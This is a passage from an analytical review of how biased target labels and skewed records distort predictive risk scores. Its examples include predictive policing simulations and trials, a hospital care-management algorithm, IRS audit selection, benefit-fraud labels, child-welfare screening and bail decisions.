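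The correction cancels only the effect of visiting one area more often than the other. If officers notice a larger share of offences on each visit to one area, the filtered data will still overstate that area's share of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work when discovered and reported crime no longer reflect true crime. The correction also requires a police force to know which of its records came from its own patrols.

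### Drug crime in Oakland

The urn study built on an earlier simulation of Oakland. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted a measure of crime that did not come from police, and chose drug use because a public-health survey asks people about it. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of the city, an artificial set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real ones, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a map grid.

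Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland after adjusting for population density, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere in the city.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This is the result critics of predictive policing usually cite, and it involves no feedback. The algorithm, which Lum and Isaac described as "predicting future policing, not future crime", reproduced a pattern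 already in the records.

They tested feedback separately by increasing the crimes observed in a square by 20% each time the algorithm flagged it, and including the extra crimes in the data for later days. The predicted rate in flagged squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, since nobody had measured how many more drug offences Oakland officers would find by spending longer in a place.

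One objection is that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, answered it in the group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She cites research that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events, and adds that about 65% of the police incidents concerned possession. About a third did not, however, and drug dealing may well cluster on particular streets, so some of the 200-fold difference could be real. Her stronger answer is that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra findings in flagged squares would distort even a perfect set of records.

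### The developers' reply

The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study hypothetical, since PredPol is not normally used for drug crime and Oakland did not use it. The Markup (2021), a news site, also noted that the study used no predictions the company had actually made.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, makes the more specific objection that most place-based systems rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary, robbery and assault, and not on arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The three concede that a feedback loop may be possible with reported crime, but say it would draw police towards places where residents are calling for help. They tested the algorithm on reported-crime data in a Los Angeles trial, covered in a later section.

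The reply is a good reason not to treat the Oakland figures as a description of PredPol in use. The urn formula also supports the reply, because if discovered incidents have no weight, A's share of patrols equals its share of reports and the feedback loop disappears.

Lum responds in the FAQ that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and so were very similar to the data PredPol uses. This answers only part of the objection, because the drug incidents in police reports are often ones that officers found themselves. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac add that Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police department cancelled the contract, and that Hamden, Connecticut, had invited vendors to bid for a system to predict gang activity and drug crime. These facts make the scenario plausible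 but don't show that it happened.

More importantly, they argue that residents' reports can also misrepresent crime, because people in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police. The Oakland study did not test this.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, did test it, with a simulation that contains no arrests and no discovered incidents. They needed reporting rates for separate parts of one city, which are rarely available, and took them from a 2014 survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce of about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of crime over six months, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

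The researchers generated six years of artificial crime that matched the survey's victimisation rates, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its surveyed reporting rate. They trained one aftershock model, similar to PredPol's, on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. In each of 50 runs, each model chose 50 one-kilometre grid squares as hot spots every day for 189 days, covering about 5.7% of the city's area each day.

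The model with complete data chose about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model with only reported crimes chose too few in some and too many in others. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%, and the second model predicted only 20.4% of its true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 13% of people were victims and 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1% of the true number. Multiplying the victimisation rate by the reporting rate suggests the same pattern, since about 2.3% of Usaquén's residents reported a crime, compared with 3.6% of Kennedy's.

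The amount of crime needed to attract a patrol also differed by district. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, the least dangerous square that the model flagged had on average 2.7 times as much true crime as the least dangerous flagged square in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors, so the aftershock formula was not the cause.

Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. The number of hot spots per district came out roughly right, but the model still often chose the wrong squares within a district. A single rate raises the figure for every square in the district by the same factor, so it can't show which squares had the most unreported crimes. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to supply that. Victim surveys also usually record where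 people live, not where the crime took place.

This answers part of the developers' reply, because removing arrests from the data does not make the predictions accurate if reporting varies enough between places. The result is weaker evidence that predictive policing harms poor or minority neighbourhoods in particular. Usaquén, which lost most of its hot spots, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the researchers found no clear link between a district's wealth and the direction of its prediction error. They had no data on race.

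The result also doesn't show how large the error was in any US city that used PredPol. The Los Angeles trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Americans report most vehicle thefts to police, which leaves less room for reporting rates to differ between districts than in Bogotá, where the rate for crime overall was below 34% in every district.

### Baltimore and other recent simulations

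The Bogotá simulation has unequal reporting but no patrols. *FairSense* (2025) adds patrols to a similar design. Police go to the 50 squares with the highest predictions, and the extra officers discover more crime there, which can raise later predictions.

It is just as important for a police force to know how PredPol compares with the method it would replace. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. The researchers used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols from the start of 2019. They tested two versions of the mapping, one based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of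 officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

PredPol put officers near the most crime, on average, in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police share in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. But its distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with one-month hot-spot mapping and in three with the longer version, and the one-month version was the least even of the three methods throughout. A force that replaces PredPol with its old hot-spot maps would therefore still have the feedback problem.

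The direction of PredPol's error depended on the crime records it used. Records of aggravated assault shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while records of all crimes shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Unlike in the urn model, the drift was not steady, and the gap between neighbourhoods sometimes shrank when real crime patterns changed during the year.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge a major limitation of these results. They treated Baltimore's police records as the true list of crimes and assumed the same 40% chance of reporting in every neighbourhood. The simulation can therefore show how feedback adds to the error in the records, but it can't detect error that was there at the start. Such error was the main finding in both Oakland and Bogotá.

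Reporting rates can change with policing. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of crime policy in Bolivia, separates true victimisation from police reports and makes reporting depend partly on trust in institutions, so a reform that improves trust can increase police records even if crime does not rise. A model like PredPol's would treat the new reports as a rise in crime and send more patrols.

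The urn, Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore simulations also leave out crime prevention, which is why police patrol hot spots. If patrols prevent crime, fewer people in those places have crimes to report, and the model lowers its predictions there. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a force could then withdraw officers from the neighbourhoods where they were doing the most good.

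## Comparison studies: checking the target label against a second measure of the goal

Simulations can show how skewed records might affect a risk score. To find out whether they have distorted a particular score, researchers need a second measure of the goal, preferably from a source other than the agency's own case files. They can then check whether people with the same risk score also have similar results on the second measure. If one group is sicker or more dangerous than another group with the same scores, the label has caused the score to rank people in the wrong order.

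### Health costs and health needs

The standard example comes from medicine, where many risk scores use spending as a stand-in for need. US health systems use these scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such scores to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. They had its scores, inputs and target label, as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders almost never get.

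The programme's goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The label was a patient's total medical spending over the following year. As a second measure, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic illnesses and looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the score only against its target label, spending, would have passed it.

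But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and at that cut-off Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia at any score.

The cause was a difference in spending on equally sick people. On average, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when they are insured, and that distrust and doctors' perceptions of Black patients also reduce the care they receive. The model did not use race as an input, but its predictions still reflected the difference because they accurately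 forecast spending.

To show how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known in advance, so a better label would raise the share by less.

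### Changing the label

As a remedy, they tested relabelling, which keeps the inputs and the fitting method and changes only the outcome the model learns to predict. They trained three models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

| Target label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
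|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The choice of label affected who was in the group much more than it affected accuracy, and the Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer who compared the three models only on accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one over another.

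After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then worked together, unpaid, on a better version, and NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers offered other developers free help.

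Some of that 84% was to be expected, since the new label included health, which was also the measure used to check it. The figure shows that the ranking improved, but not whether patients became healthier. That depends on whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, as hospitals had assumed.

Total spending, the original label, was a defensible choice. Insurers run these programmes partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged them on how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on services such as primary care and help at home. Avoidable spending would therefore have matched what the programmes do better than total spending did, even for an insurer that cared only about money.

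### Tax audits chosen at random

An enforcement agency seldom has a second measure comparable to a blood test, because it investigates the people it suspects and learns little about the others. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is an exception. Each year it also audits a random sample of taxpayers and checks their returns almost line by line.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 of these random audits as their second measure, alongside about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method on people whose race they knew from other records. Because race was estimated, they gave their results as ranges, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate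 of everyone else.

Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The IRS audited an estimated 3.00% of Black claimants, compared with 1.04% of other claimants. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

The IRS designed its main selection programme for these claimants to find people who had claimed too much in credits, but it could instead have looked for the most unpaid tax from any source. Elzayn and colleagues simulated both policies on the randomly audited returns, keeping the overall audit rate at its real level of 1.45%. They ran each policy twice, once with a model's predictions and once with the true amounts. Nobody knows the true amounts before an audit, but using them in the simulation separates the effect of the goal from the effect of prediction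 errors.

| How the IRS picks returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

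Changing the target reverses the racial gap. Of the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% listed a child or other dependant who didn't qualify. Most of the returns with the largest total underreporting had hidden business income instead. Credits are capped, so a high earner who reports very little income can owe far more than a parent who misread the rules. The taxpayers with the most hidden business income were disproportionately not Black.

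Prediction errors widened the gap from 1.08 percentage points when choosing by true overclaims to 1.75 when choosing by predicted overclaims. The available data may be part of the reason. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child qualifies, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

A model can predict either how many dollars of credit a return overclaims or the chance that it overclaims by at least a set amount. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice explained the racial gap, which depended instead on the kind of error the agency was looking for.

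The IRS also has a practical reason to prefer looking for credit errors. It can check a dependant by post, and an audit costs it about $23 in staff time if the claimant has no substantial business income, compared with about $370 if they do. Targeting total underreporting instead would raise the share of these audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93% and multiply costs nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would be worth more than the extra cost, but in the short run the agency would probably have to do fewer audits. The IRS has since said it will study whether it can check more business income by post.

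The study does not prove that the IRS chose a bad label, because that depends on the agency's goal. The US budget office lists these credits among the programmes most prone to improper payments, and a government may decide to police them first. The label fits that goal fairly well, and only the prediction errors would need fixing. But if the goal is to recover unpaid tax, the label leads the IRS to audit the wrong people. Congress did not require the IRS to put credits first, so the agency can change its priority. Some uncertainty remains about the comparison because the real selection process is confidential and the study had to simulate it, although the simulated audit rates were close to the real ones.

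### Arrests and violent incidents

Fogliato and colleagues compared arrests for violence with police incident reports. This is the nearest equivalent to investigating randomly chosen citizens for undetected assaults, which a police force can't do. The incidents included about 2.7 million simple assaults, 596,324 aggravated assaults, 101,133 robberies, 103,309 rapes and 9,181 murders.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
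|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The offence affects the chance of arrest more than the offender's race does. Police arrest someone for about three in four of these murders but only about one in four rapes, so a model trained on arrests will badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

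Place matters about as much. For simple assault, the arrest rate ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. In Tennessee, it was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. In both areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but statewide the rate was 20 points higher for White offenders. Memphis accounts for most of this gap. It had 51% of the state's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

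At those rates, someone in Memphis would have to commit about twice as many simple assaults as someone in Nashville to be arrested the same number of times. A statewide score trained on arrests would therefore underestimate the risk in Memphis, where 89% of identified offenders were Black. This error would spare some people unwarranted attention, but it would also leave their likely victims, most of them Black, with less protection.

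Fogliato and colleagues give two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Incident reports contain little about whether witnesses cooperated, so the researchers can't distinguish between the two. Forces dealing with a larger share of Black offenders did not have fewer officers per incident, so a shortage of staff is not an obvious explanation.

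This comparison is weaker than the medical and tax studies. The second measure comes from the same police forces as the label, so it omits every assault that nobody reported. Some forces may also fail to submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are. The researchers concluded that they could not correct the label with these data alone. They also did not test any particular risk score, so the study gives a reason to distrust arrest labels across cities and offences but does not show how inaccurate a given score is.

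### Benefit fraud and honest mistakes

Arrest records leave out real events, but a label can also include events that don't belong in it. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a file. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), the UK Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, used a label that recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. A claimant who forgot to report a change in working hours counted the same as one who claimed for a child who didn't exist.

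Suppose 1,000 people with complicated claims make 60 honest mistakes and commit 10 frauds, while 1,000 people with simple claims make 20 honest mistakes and commit 30 frauds. The label counts both mistakes and frauds, so its rate is 7% for the first group and 5% for the second. A model trained on this label will direct investigators toward the first group, although fraud is three times as common in the second.

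Coston adds that later investigations found more errors for some groups, including some defined by age or disability. In its own fairness analysis in February 2024, the department had found statistically significant disparities in a model that checks requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Campaigners obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law. The department responded that a member of staff always makes the final decision on a claim.

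A human decision can stop the department from refusing an honest claimant, but the claimant may still wait longer for the money, and the model's scores still determine where staff spend their time. A fairness analysis that counts every inaccurate claim as a correct hit can't show whether the model is detecting fraud or error. To find out, the department would need investigators to separate fraud from error in a sample of inaccurate claims, then compare their findings with the scores. The department could also keep the label and argue that an overpayment costs the public the same whatever caused it. It should then call the model an overpayment detector, since a claimant flagged for possible fraud faces a more serious suspicion.

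### Foster placements and hospital injuries

A label that depends on an agency's own decisions can still track the goal. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score based on the chance that a child will be removed from home and placed in foster care within two years. The goal is to protect children from harm. Since officials and courts decide on placements, one could reasonably suspect that the score only predicts their decisions.

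*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with hospital records of injuries. Children with the highest scores had substantially more hospital visits for injuries than children with low scores. The model was not trained on those visits, so this is evidence that foster placement carries information about danger.

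Critics also question, as Coston puts it, whether such tools simply flag families who interact more with social services. Government databases record a family's use of public clinics and welfare payments, but not its visits to a private therapist it pays for itself. The score could then rate a family that relies on public services as riskier merely because the county has more records on it.

The reply is that an injured child goes to hospital whichever services the parents use, so scores that measured only the use of services would be unlikely to rise with injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that the scores measure nothing else, but families that use public services could still get higher scores than equally dangerous families that don't. Researchers could settle this with the test that exposed the flaw in the hospital label. Among children with the same score, they would compare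 injuries in families that use many public services with injuries in families that use few. If the first group had fewer injuries, the critics would be right, even though high scores go with more injuries overall.

### Judges and doctors use proxies too

Agencies can fairly point out that without a score, someone still has to choose the cases. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, and cite a study of how US housing authorities rank applicants for rent vouchers. The authorities' priority categories combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, and did not aim at any specific housing outcome. A model at least has a stated target that outsiders can check.

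*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison between an algorithm and human decision-makers. It examines bail decisions for several hundred thousand defendants in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law requires judges to consider the risk that the defendant will not return to court, so the target label was a missed court date.

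The researchers partly addressed the problem of selective labels by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until the total share of defendants jailed matched a strict judge's. The outcome was known for everyone the algorithm left free, because the lenient judges had released them all. The algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges'. In a wider simulation, which required assumptions about jailed defendants, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

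Judges may consider more than the risk of a missed court date. A judge who jails a defendant with a good attendance record may be worried about violence. If so, the algorithm does better than the judge on a goal the judge wasn't pursuing. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias, because the label omits something the decision-maker values. They checked for it by looking at other outcomes, including rearrests for violent crimes, and found that the algorithm could reduce those as well. It could also do so while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

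That is a strong answer for any goal that leaves a record. It is less convincing for violence that never leads to an arrest, because the check on violent crime also uses police data. But the judges depend on arrests too, since they infer danger from the charge and the criminal record, both of which begin with an arrest. If arrests are skewed, so is the judges' main evidence, and their decisions can't serve as the correct answers for grading the algorithm.

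A fairer comparison would test both the people and the model against a second measure, and the hospital study came close to this. Doctors saw the risk scores and could decide which patients to enrol in the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic illnesses in the sample, compared with 7.6% for the same number of patients with the worst predicted health.

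The doctors did little to correct the score, even though they could see the patients' records. The simulations leave out some practical limits, such as which clinics took part, so the doctors had less room to improve on the score than these figures suggest. The study also can't show whom the doctors would have chosen without seeing a score. Still, it weakens the common defence that a human reviewer will catch the errors a bad label causes.

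### Whether agencies should predict individuals at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 documents, chose eight applications for close study, and tested each against seven criticisms, all of which applied to every application. They conclude that the practice fails on its own terms because it does not deliver the accuracy and efficiency its supporters use to justify it. They reject the idea that a better label or a favourable comparison with judges would be enough.

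One criticism is that the target label doesn't match what the agency cares about. Another is that the people in the training data are rarely the people the agency applies the model to. A third is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* uses bail as an example. A judge who sets a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely, in which case the score looks accurate partly because of the harm it caused.

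The New York simulation compared choices about whom to release and whom to jail, and took the behaviour of released defendants as given. It did not test whether jail itself changes what people do later, or whether a text message would have brought some of the released defendants back to court.

Still, a criticism that applies to all eight cases may also apply to whatever replaces them. Judges work from imperfect signs of danger, meet defendants unlike those they have seen before, and set the same high bail. Wang and colleagues can answer that developers are asking for the change, so developers should have to prove that it works. They propose 27 questions for that purpose. This seems right when an agency wants to introduce a score. It gives less guidance when the existing practice is known to be bad, because that practice can stay in place without ever having met the same standard of proof.

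The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The bail study shows that a model can beat judges on recorded outcomes, which *Against Predictive Optimization* would consider insufficient. The medical study shows that a poor label, one of the paper's criticisms, can be a serious problem in practice but can be mostly fixed where someone has a better measure. Without such a measure, neither side can tell whether a particular score is better than the officials it would guide.

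### What makes a second measure useful

A second measure can miss most of the true events and still be useful, provided that its errors differ from those in the label. In the earlier example, arrest counts made the first of two equally violent districts look twice as violent as the second. If the reason is that victims in the second district call the police half as often, incident reports will show the same false difference, because both measures depend on someone telling the police. Hospital records would show that the districts are equal even if the hospital treated only one victim in ten, as long as that share was the same in both districts.

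Random selection removes the most serious shared error in the tax study because suspicion plays no part in who gets audited. Some error remains, since even a line-by-line audit misses some hidden income, mostly among the very rich. That is a minor problem for a study of low-income claimants but would be a serious one for a study of millionaires.

In the medical study, the illness count and spending both depend on patients seeing a doctor, so their errors overlap. Black patients made slightly fewer outpatient visits and probably had more undiagnosed illness, so the measured gap is likely to be too small. The laboratory results, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, show a gap in the same direction.

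In the Allegheny comparison, foster placements and injuries are connected less obviously. US doctors must report suspected abuse, so an injury can lead to a referral and then to a foster placement. Some of the link between scores and injuries could come from hospitals alerting the county, particularly for injuries that doctors classified as abuse. Accidents and other injuries that doctors did not report would give a more independent test.

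For violence in general, hospital records of stab and gunshot wounds are a promising second measure, since badly injured people usually seek treatment even if they won't speak to the police. The records show who was hurt and sometimes where, but rarely who did it. A police force could use them to check a score that ranks neighbourhoods, but they would help the probation department much less, because it has to rank the people who might commit the violence.

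## Field trials: whether acting on the score served the mission

A second measure can show whether a score ranks the most dangerous people or places first, but not whether acting on that ranking makes anyone safer. Testing that requires comparing outcomes when the agency uses the score with outcomes when it does something else.

The people at highest risk may not be the best people to visit. Suppose the probation department can visit 100 people and has two groups of 100 to choose from. Without visits, 30 people in the first group and 15 in the second would each commit a violent act. In the first group, many people avoid their officer, so visits prevent only a tenth of the violence. In the second, they prevent 40%. Visiting the first group prevents three acts and visiting the second prevents six, but a perfectly accurate risk score would send officers to the first. The department needs to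 know the effect of a visit,

effect(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, no visit) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, visit),

where Y is violence and x is what the department knows about the person. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets a visit, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the average effect.

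### Two maps a day in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of PredPol's aftershock model in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the model and a crime analyst separately predicted where burglary, car theft or theft from cars would occur, each marking 20 boxes, 150 metres square, on a map for each shift. A random draw decided which map the officers would get. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which was which. Officers had no special tactics to follow and spent spare time in the boxes. The trial covered 510 days, counting each division's days separately.

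Each day's condition was drawn by lot, so the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions. The table compares the results. The arrest counts come from a follow-up by Brantingham and colleagues, who scaled up the algorithm figure for North Hollywood to match the larger number of analyst days there. The crimes per day are calculated from the totals that Mohler and colleagues published.

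| Division | Map | Share of target crimes inside the boxes | Target crimes per day, whole division | Arrests inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Algorithm | 6.4% | 5.6 | 61 |
| Foothill | Analyst | 3.2% | 5.6 | 33 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 3.4% | 8.7 | 57 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 1.6% | 8.9 | 34 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 3.9% | 8.4 | 208 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 2.2% | 8.4 | 102 |

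The algorithm predicted where crime would happen about twice as well as the analysts did. It also beat an analyst in Kent, England, where the researchers compared predictions without giving them to officers. But crime in the Los Angeles divisions was only about 1% lower overall on days when officers carried the algorithm's map than on days when they carried the analysts' map. With roughly 2,000 crimes under each map, chance alone could easily produce a 3% difference, so the trial is consistent with either no advantage for the algorithm or a modest one.

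Mohler and colleagues' best-known result, a 7.4% fall in crime, comes from a different analysis, of how crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. On analyst days, each extra 1,000 minutes went with about half a crime fewer, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

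The trial randomized which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. On days with many burglaries, officers are busy answering calls and have less time to patrol the boxes, so crime would tend to be higher on days with little box patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing. The estimate is also large relative to the amount of crime in the boxes. In Southwest, only 4.7% of target crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers were using the analyst's map, so patrols would have had to prevent crime well outside the boxes to cut the division's crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues think this is possible, because an offender who sees a patrol may avoid committing crimes for hours.

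The 7.4% figure also does not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts. The two slopes differ by about half a crime per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the estimates are independent. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original trial, concede that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm's reduction was larger. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts' maps.

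The trial measured success by reported crime, the same kind of record the model learned from. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport all three offences but argue that this affects both maps equally. Their argument is sound for comparisons between days in the same division, since residents don't know which map is in use. But if the model missed streets where victims seldom call the police, as in the Bogotá simulation, the trial's crime counts would have missed the same victims.

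Two of the paper's authors founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. These ties are a reason to repeat the trial independently, although the design and counts are published in enough detail for a sceptic to check the main claim.

### Arrests in the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues also used the trial to look for racial bias in arrests. Across whole divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested were similar on algorithm and analyst days, and total arrests did not rise significantly. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, which the researchers attribute to there being more crime there. Per reported crime in the boxes, officers made about as many arrests with the algorithm's map as with the analysts' map in two divisions, and fewer in Foothill.

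The ethnic mix of arrests inside the boxes did not change significantly either, but this test had little data. In Southwest, 76% of the people arrested in the algorithm's boxes were Black (158 of 208), compared with 70% in the analyst's (71 of 102). That difference could be due to chance, or it could be real but too small for the trial to detect.

The study compared the algorithm with the analysts' maps, so an algorithm that merely preserved an existing bias would pass this test. Brantingham and colleagues say their results don't show whether arrests were biased to begin with. The study also counted only arrests, so it omits people whom officers stopped, searched and released. The researchers limit their conclusion to a model that uses reported property crime, and say there may be reason for pessimism about one that uses arrests or personal information.

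### Different tactics with the same map

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a different model in 2012, and RAND, a US research organisation, published an evaluation in 2014. The police grouped six districts into similar pairs and randomly chose one district from each pair to use predictive maps. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. The model divided each district into squares 400 feet wide and estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each square over the next month. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the experiment tested the predictions and not the value of patrolling.

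RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. With only six districts and monthly crime counts that were low and variable, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The police force also departed from its plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial.

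Without an agreed plan, the commands used their maps differently. In two districts under one commander, officers on dedicated patrols stopped people for minor violations or suspicious behaviour and asked what they knew about local property crime. In the third district, officers also had to answer ordinary calls, and they concentrated on drugs and truancy. The model predicted burglary and theft, so this command would have been working on the wrong problem even if every prediction had been right.

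In the first four months, property crime in the first two districts was 35% lower relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant difference. The third district showed no significant change. In the last three months, when officers put in few hours, crime in the experimental districts rose relative to the comparison districts, though not significantly.

The early fall in crime is encouraging, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of one command over a few months. That command also put in about 2,030 officer hours per district, compared with 1,172 in the third district. The extra hours or the tactics could have reduced crime without the predictions, and RAND could not tell which of the three, if any, was responsible.

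Shreveport's 35% fall did not last, but a figure like it would probably look decisive if it came from a police force's own pilot. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* recounts that during a 2013 pilot of PredPol in Atlanta, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones and rose in zones without the software. These falls were much smaller than Shreveport's, but the force then extended the software to the whole city.

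RAND also considers whether the idea was at fault, since officers may have learned little from the predictions. The predicted hot spots changed so little that the analysts soon ran the model monthly instead of weekly. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* advises future researchers to check how differently the two kinds of map would direct patrols. This check takes little effort, and a trial would have nothing to test if officers would patrol the same streets with either map.

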